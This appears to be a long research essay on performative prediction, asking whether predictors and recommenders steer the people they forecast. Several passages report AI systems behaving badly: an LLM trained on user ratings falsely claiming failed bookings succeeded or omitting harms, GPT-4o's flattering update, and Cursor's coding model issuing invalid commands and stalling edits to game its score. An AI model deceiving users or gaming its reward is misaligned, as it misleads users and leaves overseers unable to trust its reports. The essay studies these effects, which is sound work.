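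Q-learning can exploit the same correlation without any outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, it averages the rewards that have followed each action and takes the action with the higher average. In this experiment, it also chose at random in 10% of rounds. If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating. But the agent tends to repeat itself, so most of the rewards it records for an action come from rounds in which its previous action was the same. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time.

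In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. Random defections during a cooperative stretch earn about 0.45 each, which raises the average for defecting until the agent switches to it. Repeated defection then loses about 0.45 per round, which lowers the average until the agent returns to cooperating. For these gains and losses to average −0.07, the agent must spend about 14 rounds in cooperative stretches for every round in a defecting one, so it cooperates nearly 90% of the time. REINFORCE avoids this cycle because it learns from actions taken under its current policy, and under a fixed policy the previous action doesn't help predict the present one.

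The effect was less robust than the figure of three in five suggests. Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of the full 30 runs, which include those five. Even that required a hand-set start, in which the agent had an invented memory of defecting and losing ½, and its first real action followed cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000, though they acknowledge that they haven't proved it permanent.

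### Cooperation among other Q-learners

The closest later evidence comes from economists who study whether pricing algorithms can collude. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analysed separate Q-learners that play against each other and found that their estimates tend to move together. They call this spontaneous coupling and regard it as a form of collusion, although it doesn't rely on the players monitoring each other. The finding is related to Krueger and colleagues' result but doesn't replicate it, because their agent plays against its own past instead of a second learner.

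Theory also helps to explain why the agents kept switching. According to the analysis summarised in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), players without memory have no equilibrium in which cooperation has the higher estimated value, but they can have one with partial cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a more general result, by Bell and colleagues from 2021, about environments that respond to the learner's policy itself. In these environments, learners that estimate the value of actions can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning roughly one whose actions still look best once the environment has responded to it. Steady cooperation isn't ratifiable, since an agent that always cooperates would gain by defecting once.

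The amount of cooperation also depends on details that a designer might consider unimportant. In the simulations of *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), reducing the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005 confined cooperation to a much narrower range of payoffs. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) reviews other work in which random fluctuations make cooperation easier to reach. So Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 isn't reliably short-sighted or reliably far-sighted.

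### A recommender and a remedy that didn't transfer

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. If a learner gives up reward for a later benefit, the next learner in that copy receives the benefit, so a competitor's score rises instead of its own. If there are more copies than rounds between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

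In both tests, context swapping reduced steering almost to the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run that used context swapping produced mostly cooperative behaviour.

The same researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learns to predict which article a user will click, and its predictions determine the article at the top of the page. Showing a user an article raises that user type's interest in similar articles. User types visit more often when they like what they see and less often when they don't. The recommender therefore changes its users whatever its training method, and the researchers tested whether an outer loop makes the change larger.

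Each trial had 20 recommenders, with or without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten rounds. Over 20 trials, the outer loop made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, however, the outer loop was associated with extra change only above 60% accuracy. Below that, it was associated with less change than plain training. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive.

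This is weaker evidence of steering than the two tests provide. The outer loop copies a recommender's network but not its users, so it may reward a network whose users happened to be predictable as well as one that made them predictable. The results also held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. In most runs, a single user type took over within a few hundred rounds.

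Context swapping failed here. Without an outer loop, it mainly slowed learning, and with an outer loop, it had no noticeable effect on how much users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the environment become different, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong for another. A real platform would have the same problem if it rotated models among user groups that had grown different.

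### Which ordinary practices are outer loops?

Few companies run population-based training on their users, but many select among models. That selection can reveal an incentive to steer if each model's predictions affect the data it later faces and its score includes those effects. Tuning a model's settings on live users can meet these conditions, but tuning them on stored records doesn't, because every candidate faces the same data. Population-based training is also unusually powerful because it copies everything a learner has learned, while most tuning methods only choose settings such as the learning rate.

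The length of an A/B test can determine what it selects for. Suppose that two versions of a recommender were both trained only to predict the next click. Version A gets 10 clicks a day from each user. Version B gets 9 a day in the first week, while it changes what users like, and 12 a day afterwards. A one-week test favours A by 70 clicks to 63, but a four-week test favours B by 315 to 280.

A firm that chooses models by long-run engagement must keep each user on one version for weeks to measure whether they stay, which is the opposite of context swapping. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) describes platforms that use A/B tests and machine learning to optimise everything from page design to recommendations for clicks and watch time, though they usually can't observe how much users benefit. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) mentions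 a group of Twitter users who had a chronological feed from 2016 onwards. Researchers were still comparing their activity with that of other users in 2022.

These outer loops are probably much weaker than the ones in the tests. According to the same 2024 review, platforms want the ranking weights that maximise long-term retention, but finding them takes many large, long experiments, so platforms can try only a small part of the possible range. Krueger and colleagues used populations of up to 1,000 learners and needed frequent selection to produce failures. A company that compares five candidates every month has few chances to find a version that does better by changing its users, unless its engineers or its training method already tend to produce such versions.

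OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model shows how selection on users' behaviour can work. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions and A/B tested a handful of them with users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter users and keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's later statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent but does pay attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly.

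A score based on whether users return covers more than one conversation, so it can reward a model for effects that appear later. But people also return to a product because it is useful, and the published accounts don't separate this from the model's influence on users. The flattery seems to have come mostly from training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The A/B tests then didn't prevent the model's release, because users liked it.

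### When the user's reaction is the reward

A short-sighted objective offers much less protection against steering when the reward is a user's reaction. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, steering lowers reward now and raises it a round later, so a discount factor of 0 gives the later gain no weight. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings can influence a user and receive the reward in the same turn, so even the most short-sighted learner is exposed to the incentive to steer.

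*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* showed this with simulated conversations of only one or two turns. In one setting, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings if the model admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. The paper's result on targeting a small minority came from a therapy setting, where only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour.

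Another setting comes closer to steering over time. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings in the same conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The paper calls this setup unrealistic. It also reports no significant increase in harmful behaviour when the model was trained with horizons of up to ten steps rather than one or two. But training was unstable at that length, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a better long-horizon method would do.

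Filtering the training data had mixed results. When a second model vetoed problematic conversations, the booking model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that training models to give true answers can inadvertently reward subtler deception.

Researchers at Meta have since trained a language model on the reactions of real users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users can attach a heart emoji to a chatbot's message, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% when the new reward had a weight of 0.1 and by 28%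 at a weight of 0.3. The average helpfulness score fell by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

Part of the gain came from the model saying goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the heavier weight, and the model sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. This looks like short-sighted exploitation, since a learner that valued later conversation would have little reason to end one early. The longer horizon came from the researchers, who chose hearts as the reward partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

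Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs an even faster loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company retrains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the method reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. But Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, and the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those tasks didn't count against it. This changed which data the model was scored on, and the model benefited without waiting for a later round. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

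The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Neither trick required the model to change what users wanted, so both are closer to gaming a score than to steering a population.

Training language models on retention would bring them closer to Krueger and colleagues' tests, because the reward would depend on what users did days or weeks after an answer. Han and colleagues would like to explore signals such as retention and trust, but they warn that these long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a model's responses than hearts are.

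## How much power to steer do deployed systems have?

Most of the learners described so far acted on populations whose reactions a researcher had specified. A deployed learner can gain from steering only if its predictions change people's behavior.

### The furthest a firm could move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this. A firm has a set of possible actions F, such as the models it could deploy. Person u's data are z(u) now and would be z_f(u) if the firm took action f. The firm's performative power is

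P = max over f in F of the average, over all people u, of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The investigator chooses which data to look at and how to measure distance. For a video platform, z(u) might be the time a viewer spends on radical content, with distance in minutes. P is the furthest the firm could move the data with any available action, whereas the sensitivity ε is a rate. An outsider can therefore estimate P without seeing the firm's model or knowing its objective. Measuring the effect of any single action gives a lower bound, because P is the maximum effect over all available actions.

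Hardt and colleagues prove that low power leaves little to gain from anticipation. Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, and a firm fits a model θ_SL to data from any past deployment, ignoring its influence. Then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

The data under any model lie within P of the current data, so the data under two different models are at most 2P apart. The fitted model's loss on its own data is therefore at most 2LP higher than on the training data, and the optimal model's loss on its own data is at most 2LP lower. On the training data the fitted model does at least as well as the optimal one, so the gap between their losses, each on its own data, is at most 4LP. If the firm trains on current data, each model's data are within P of the training data, and the bound falls to 2LP.

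If a firm's predictions of a yes-or-no outcome are scored by squared error and can affect only that outcome, flipping one outcome changes the loss by at most 1, so L is 1. If no action by the firm could change the outcome for more than 1% of people, a firm that retrains on current data has a risk within 0.02 of the lowest possible.

A learner with high power to steer may gain nothing by using it. In the earlier example with a fixed amount of noise, the learner could move the average outcome but had no reason to. Measured power also depends on when the investigator measures the outcome. If a prediction's effect builds up over ten rounds, a measurement after one round understates what a planner could do.

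### Why competition tends to lower it

Morgenstern recognised in 1928 that a monopoly forecast differs in influence from one of several competing forecasts, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note. Hardt and colleagues analyse a market in which each person picks one of C firms at random, so a firm that changes its model reaches only 1/C of the population. As C grows, the market approaches a performatively stable model, even though every firm takes its own influence into account.

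The biased coin shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the coin responds to the average of the firms' predictions and each firm wants the lowest squared error. In equilibrium, every firm chooses

θ = μ/(1 − ε(1 + 1/C))

When μ and ε are both 0.2, θ is 0.333 for a monopoly, 0.286 for two firms and 0.256 for ten, compared with a stable value of 0.25. Each firm bears the full penalty for an overconfident forecast but changes the coin's odds only a little. If the firms collude, θ returns to 0.333.

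Competition also lets people leave. Hardt and colleagues model applicants who alter their features to get accepted, as a video maker might alter videos to please a recommender. No applicant puts in more effort than the service's added value over their next-best option justifies, which limits how far the firm can push them. When two firms offer identical services, neither has any power in the model's equilibrium. Applicants go to the firm with the lower bar for acceptance, so a firm that raises its bar loses applicants instead of making them work harder. Neither firm can lower its bar further without losing money.

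That result requires perfect substitutes, and a social network that all of someone's friends use is not interchangeable with an empty one. Unlike competition, personalisation increases the power to steer, because a single threshold for everyone moves only the people near it, while a threshold set for each person can push them as far as they are willing to go.

### One place down the results page

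In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how many clicks a search engine can redirect by changing the layout of its results in such ways.

The researchers built a browser extension and recruited 85 people through personal contacts. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, applied a randomly chosen layout and then showed the page, usually within about 40 milliseconds. Some layouts swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. The extension recorded 45,625 usable clicks over five months, almost 99% of them on Google.

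| Change on Google | Result that moved down | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap first and second results | First | 44% |
| Swap first and third results | First | About 63% |
| Swap second and third results | Second | 39% |
| Swap first and second, with ads and boxes added | First | 66% |

In the first row, the result's click rate fell from 43% to 24%. Google could make that swap itself, so its performative power over clicks on the top result is at least 0.19 for these users. The last row covers only searches that normally bring up a shopping box, about 3% of the total.

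Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66% figure to illustrate Google's power over a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's visits come through Google, 70% of those come while it ranks in the top two, and the effect is a fifth smaller than 66% to allow for the second position. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). Some of these inputs are assumptions, so the result is mainly illustrative.

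Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that retrained its ranking on raw clicks would therefore tend to keep the order it already had, which is why Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt describe all the orders they tried as close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, since the result Google ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when placed there.

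All of these effects are on single clicks. The researchers assumed that rearranging one page doesn't change how a person behaves in later searches, and they kept the rearrangements small partly to make that plausible. The experiment was not meant to detect lasting changes in anyone's habits, and could not have done so.

### A warning that should prove itself wrong

Unlike a search engine's ranking, which takes effect as soon as the page loads, a prediction about a pupil has no effect until someone at the school acts on it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that gave schools a risk score for each middle-school pupil. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did.

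*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the system's effect on graduation. The scores ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk. These differences don't show whether the labels helped any pupils.

To find out, the researchers looked for jumps in graduation rates at the cutoffs between labels, a method called regression discontinuity.

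| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates are in the hoped-for direction, but both intervals include zero. Five points would be a large benefit, roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimates apply only to pupils near the cutoffs, so they provide little evidence about those at the greatest risk.

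If the high-risk label does work, it also makes pupils near the cutoff easier to predict. Take a pupil whose forecast chance of graduating is 75.5%, and suppose the label raises the true chance from 80% to 85%. The forecast is now further from the true chance, but the expected squared error falls from 0.162 to 0.137 because the outcome is more certain. This would still not be steering, because nothing in the training process selects a model for its effect on pupils. The process is naive retraining with a delay of several years. The department fitted each year's model to the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes, so the 2020–21 model was trained on pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

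Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue that finding the pupils at risk was never the schools' main difficulty. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and selecting pupils using only information about their schools and districts would have identified an equally suitable group to help. A more accurate predictor would have had little more power over graduation unless the schools had more help to offer.

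### Ten days, seven weeks and six months of a different feed

Studies of social media feeds are more likely to find lasting change, because people see their feeds every day. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered Facebook and Instagram feeds in several ways and found no effect on political attitudes. Three later experiments, run without the platforms' cooperation, did find effects.

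In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. After three days of normal use, the extension moved such posts down for some users and added more of them for others. A week later, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than its control group did, and the second group felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero.

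Anger and sadness changed too, but only in surveys that users answered inside the feed. Emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment. The final survey took place a day after the reranking ended, so it can't show whether the change in warmth lasted longer. The researchers detected no change in time spent, reposts or likes.

In a later and much longer test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted content such as posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from reliable sources. Taken together, they reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other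 narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

Stray and colleagues suspect these effects have settled, because users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform. But they surveyed people whose feeds were still altered, so the result shows that a small effect can be sustained during the treatment, not that it would last afterwards. They expect the effect to be larger if a platform made the same changes itself, since it could also apply them on people's phones and change what creators choose to post.

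The best evidence of persistence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they paid X users to spend seven weeks on either its algorithmic or chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on party loyalty or hostility between parties. Among people who had previously used the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one changed none of the political measures.

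This is probably because the algorithm changed whom people followed. About 11.7% of the users who switched to it followed at least one of the conservative accounts in the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the users who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. The population therefore has memory, because the accounts people follow under one ranking affect what they see under the next.

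However, the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The users who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the asymmetry.

| Experiment | Duration of changed ranking | Behaviour on the platform | Views and lasting habits |
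|---|---|---|---|
| Search results (Mendler-Dünner and colleagues) | One search at a time | Top result loses 44% of its clicks when moved down one place | Not measured |
| Hostile posts on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 7 days | No detectable change | Warmth towards other party changes by 2 to 2.5 degrees |
| Five alternative feeds (Stray and colleagues) | Up to 6 months | Changes of under half a minute a day | Gap in warmth between parties narrows by 1.5 degrees |
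| Algorithmic feed on X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | Engagement rises by 0.14 standard deviations | Policy views shift by 0.12 standard deviations, and followed accounts change |

Changing what people click is evidently far easier than changing their opinions. But an average effect is only a lower bound on performative power, because shifts in opposite directions, like those of the simulated voters who polarised around a party, cancel out. The researchers also tested only a few rankings, none designed to influence people as much as possible.

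### Training for months of use

None of these experiments compared a ranking trained for the next click with one trained for later rewards. Companies have described some systems trained for later rewards. *SlateQ* (2019), a paper from Google, presents a reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of a list of recommendations, and reports live experiments with it on YouTube.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, designed to minimise the accumulated time between a user's sessions over an infinite horizon. The paper reports that Kuaishou fully launched the system and that retention and the number of daily users rose. Spotify's *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a podcast recommender that optimises listening over months. It reports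 substantially better long-term results in A/B tests than the usual practice of optimising short-term measures.

These objectives are closer to a planner's than to a next-round optimiser's, so a recommender trained on them has an incentive to change users' tastes if that would bring users back more often. But a rise in retention, such as ChatGPT users returning more often, doesn't show whether the system changed people or served them better. Carroll and colleagues could tell the two apart because they knew their simulated users' preferences.

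Outsiders generally can't do the same for a real platform. They lack the full training objective, the long-run results of internal A/B tests and the records of what each user would have seen under another ranking. Gauthier and colleagues add that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

There appears to be no public evidence that a deployed predictor has shifted its users to make them easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues give a possible example, in which a video platform could reward creators for consistency so that the popularity of their videos became easier to forecast. They cite speculation in popular science writing for the idea that firms might pursue predictability for its own sake.

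A platform could test for steering by giving one random group of users a recommender trained to take its own influence into account and another group a recommender trained only on past records. After some months, it would show both groups the same randomly chosen items and fit a new predictor to each group's choices. If the first group's choices were easier to predict, their recommender would have changed them as well as learned about them. The platform would still have to show that training had favoured that recommender because it changed users in this way.

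## Is optimising through one's influence the same as being a planner?

If a platform ran such a test and found steering, it would still not know whether its recommender was planning. Users could become easier to predict under a recommender that changes them to raise tomorrow's accuracy, or under one that accepts months of errors for a later gain.

The worry that a system built only to predict might shape events predates the mathematics of performative prediction. In October 2019, Abram Demski posted a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, on the forum LessWrong. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the story is about a forecasting system that is supposed to maximise accuracy. Its forecasts of share prices are self-fulfilling, and it nudges the world towards being more predictable.

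### Four premises

The argument that such a system becomes a planner has four premises:

1. Performative risk rewards a learner for moving the data to where its loss is lower.
2. In a stateful environment, part of that reward arrives in later rounds.
3. A good optimiser of that objective picks models for their later effects.
4. Picking actions for their later effects is planning.

Premise 1 holds only if the learner can bring about a distribution that is easier to predict, which it can't when the noise in the outcomes is fixed. But in many prediction tasks it can. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule gives a higher expected score when the outcomes are closer to certain. The usual ways of scoring forecasts therefore all create an incentive to make outcomes more predictable once forecasts influence them.

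Premise 2 is true of populations with memory, but it is ambiguous. Steering today may well lower next year's losses, but this benefits the learner only if its objective includes those losses. Of the four objectives compared earlier, only the discounted total weighs a present loss against a later gain. The next-round optimiser in the congestion example would keep forecasting 50% however well it optimised.

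For an exact optimiser of the discounted total loss, premise 3 follows from the Bellman equation. Real learners are not exact optimisers, and some training methods assign no credit for later effects even when the total loss includes them.

Premise 4 leaves out the word "predicted". Planning means choosing an action for its predicted later effects. A selection process can favour actions with useful later effects even when nothing in the system predicts those effects. This happened in the hidden-incentive experiments, where one agent consisted of a single number.

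The argument therefore works for a learner that counts later losses, faces a population with memory, can reach an easier distribution, and optimises well by forecasting. A learner that optimises only for the next round also optimises through its influence, but it is not a planner, and getting better at its task would not make it one.

### Where the credit goes

Demski's post *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why a training method can ignore later effects. Suppose a neural network answers one question slightly worse, which makes the next question much easier and lowers the total loss. Supervised learning still adjusts the network one question at a time. It weakens whatever produced the worse answer to the first question, then strengthens whatever produced the answer to the second, which need not be the part that made the second question easier.

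The manipulation can persist if the same part of the learner both manipulates and gives the easy answer that results. Demski considers this fragile, because other parts that can also give the easy answer share the reward without taking the loss from the manipulation. Reinforcement learning is different because it credits earlier actions for later rewards.

Demski compares supervised learning to a player in a Nash equilibrium. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A player's strategy affects the result directly, through how the player drives, and indirectly, through the opponent, who will swerve if they expect the player to go straight. The equilibrium calculation counts only the direct effect. Repeated gradient descent does the same when it leaves out the influence term.

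Demski tentatively concludes that selection processes produce such "partial agency" by default, because learning depends on repeated episodes with feedback. He describes these ideas as very rough intuitions and asks whether anyone can formalise them. Later experiments by Krueger and colleagues fit the idea, since learners trained with plain gradient descent ignored the later gain, while adding some outer loops led learners to pursue it.

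One commenter objected that a network trained this way might contain an optimiser with its own objective, and that this optimiser could tamper with the stored answer to the current question. Another thought this unlikely, because such an objective would require a complicated model of the computer running the network. Demski agreed with the first commenter that short-sightedness may be a weaker condition than changing only beliefs to fit the world, never the world to fit beliefs.

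### Three learners as diagrams

Causal diagrams make these differences easier to check. Let d₀ be a bank's existing records, θ₁ the model it deploys this year, d₁ the resulting borrowers, and d₂ the following year's borrowers. If the population has memory, the diagram contains the arrows θ₁ → d₁ → d₂ whatever kind of learner the bank uses. The learners differ in which losses count towards their objective.

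Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define when an objective creates an incentive to control a variable X. Suppose X responded as if the learner had made some other decision, while everything else responded to its actual decision. If this would change the expected result under every optimal policy, the objective creates an instrumental control incentive on X. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to something the objective counts.

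| Learner | Paths from the model to the losses it counts | Control incentive possible on d₁? | On d₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrainer | θ₁ → loss on d₀ | No | No |
| Next-round optimiser | θ₁ → loss on d₁, and θ₁ → d₁ → loss on d₁ | Yes | No |
| Planner | The same, and θ₁ → d₁ → d₂ → loss on d₂ | Yes | Yes |

The naive retrainer still changes its borrowers, but the arrow from θ₁ to d₁ doesn't lead to any loss included in its objective. Everitt and colleagues exclude such side effects even when every optimal policy would cause them. Their theorem covers a single decision, so applying it to the planner requires treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision.

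A path shows only that an incentive is possible, and the diagrams can't compare the strength of two incentives. An incentive to control outcomes also isn't always an incentive to steer them. In the earlier example with fixed noise, the optimal prediction and the average outcome are both 1.25. If people reacted as though the prediction had been 0, the average outcome would be 1 and the loss would rise by 0.031. The objective therefore gives an incentive to control the outcomes, but the optimal prediction is the same one that naive retraining makes.

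### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a criterion based on experiments. A system is an agent if a change in how its actions affect the world would lead it to change its policy. In the paper's example, a mouse is on ice with cheese usually to its right. The mouse moves the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise, so it tries to go right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped the other way, a mouse that had learned of the change would try to go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if someone widened the pipe.

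The next-round optimiser and the planner both meet this criterion, because the model that is best for each of them changes when the way people respond changes. More surprisingly, the naive retrainer also meets it if we look at the model it settles on. In the biased coin example, changing ε from 0.2 to −0.2 moves the stable value of θ from 0.25 to 0.167. The retrainer adapts because a change in its influence changes the data it fits.

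Kenton and colleagues find a similar path in a proposed recommender that maximises predicted clicks instead of real ones. If the predictions come from past user data, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. They interpret this as goal-directed influence. The coin example suggests a more cautious reading, in which adaptation is necessary for steering but does not prove it.

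A better experiment changes only what the learner could gain by steering. In the earlier population with memory, a running average of past predictions determines the outcomes, and changing a prediction moves that average by a tenth as much. Bias lowers the loss only if higher predictions reduce the noise, so an investigator can switch that effect on and off, or alter how much of it carries over to the next round without changing the immediate effect. The table shows the resulting bias for a planner with a discount factor of 0.99.

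| Learner | Fixed noise, 90% carries over | Reducible noise, 90% carries over | Reducible noise, 50% carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retrainer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-round optimiser | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Planner | 0 | 0.225 | 0.041 |

The naive retrainer never becomes biased. The next-round optimiser responds to the chance of less noise, but only the planner's bias depends on how long its effect lasts (the carry-over). Changing the carry-over alone can therefore distinguish planning from steering for the next round, but only if the learner can find out about the change, through retraining or in some other way.

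### Who is doing the planning?

A deployed credit-scoring model is a fixed function that turns an application into a score. It would give the same application the same score even if borrowers stopped reacting to their scores, so it seems wrong to call it a planner.

Kenton and colleagues discuss this problem using a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, so by their criterion it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

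The news recommender of Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, learned to show right-wing articles to left-wing users so that they would click more on left-wing articles later. If such articles stopped polarising people, a frozen copy of the recommender would keep showing them and lose clicks, because it cannot revise its plan. Further training would remove the tactic.

Whether the planner is the model, the training process or the bank makes little difference to a borrower, but it matters a great deal to an auditor. The scoring function may look ordinary, because the reason for using it lies in how it was compared with other functions. The auditor therefore needs to know which losses the bank counted, which borrowers it used to score the candidate functions, and how long it waited before scoring those functions.

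Splitting a system into parts can make its incentives harder to see. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward of each possible action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose what to do. Kenton and colleagues show that a diagram with the critic as the only agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the world. The incentive becomes visible when the two components are treated as a single decision-maker. A bank could divide its work similarly, with one team building accurate predictors and another deciding which to deploy.

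It also matters what we count as a decision. One borrower's score hardly affects next year's population of borrowers, but the rule that scores every borrower may affect it strongly. A diagram that treats only the individual score as a decision can therefore miss this influence. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their results through the rule they follow instead of through each decision.

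Some deployed models can also adapt without retraining. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes described in text. The model picked up the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17% of runs when the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless. Its weights were the same in both cases, so it adapted to whether the key was useful by reading the description.

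The model adapted only partly. Without the door, 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Still, a language model that reads about how its users react might do its own planning, even if its weights never change.

### A goal of low loss

Minimising loss can favour particular outcomes for people, though it may seem misleading to say that a learner has goals for them if its only objective is a low loss. Hudson shows this with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it.

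A retrained predictor alternates between two forecasts. It predicts 90%, so the patients receive extra care and 20% of them die. It then predicts 20%, so the next patients don't receive the care and 90% of them die. On average, 55% die. A predictor that minimises performative risk always predicts 70%, the forecast closest to 90% that doesn't trigger the care, so 90% die every time. Its expected squared error is 0.13, whereas any forecast that triggered the care would have an error above 0.41.

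Nobody gave this predictor a preference for death, and it only needs to foresee the outcome it is scored on, so steering can do severe harm without any planning.

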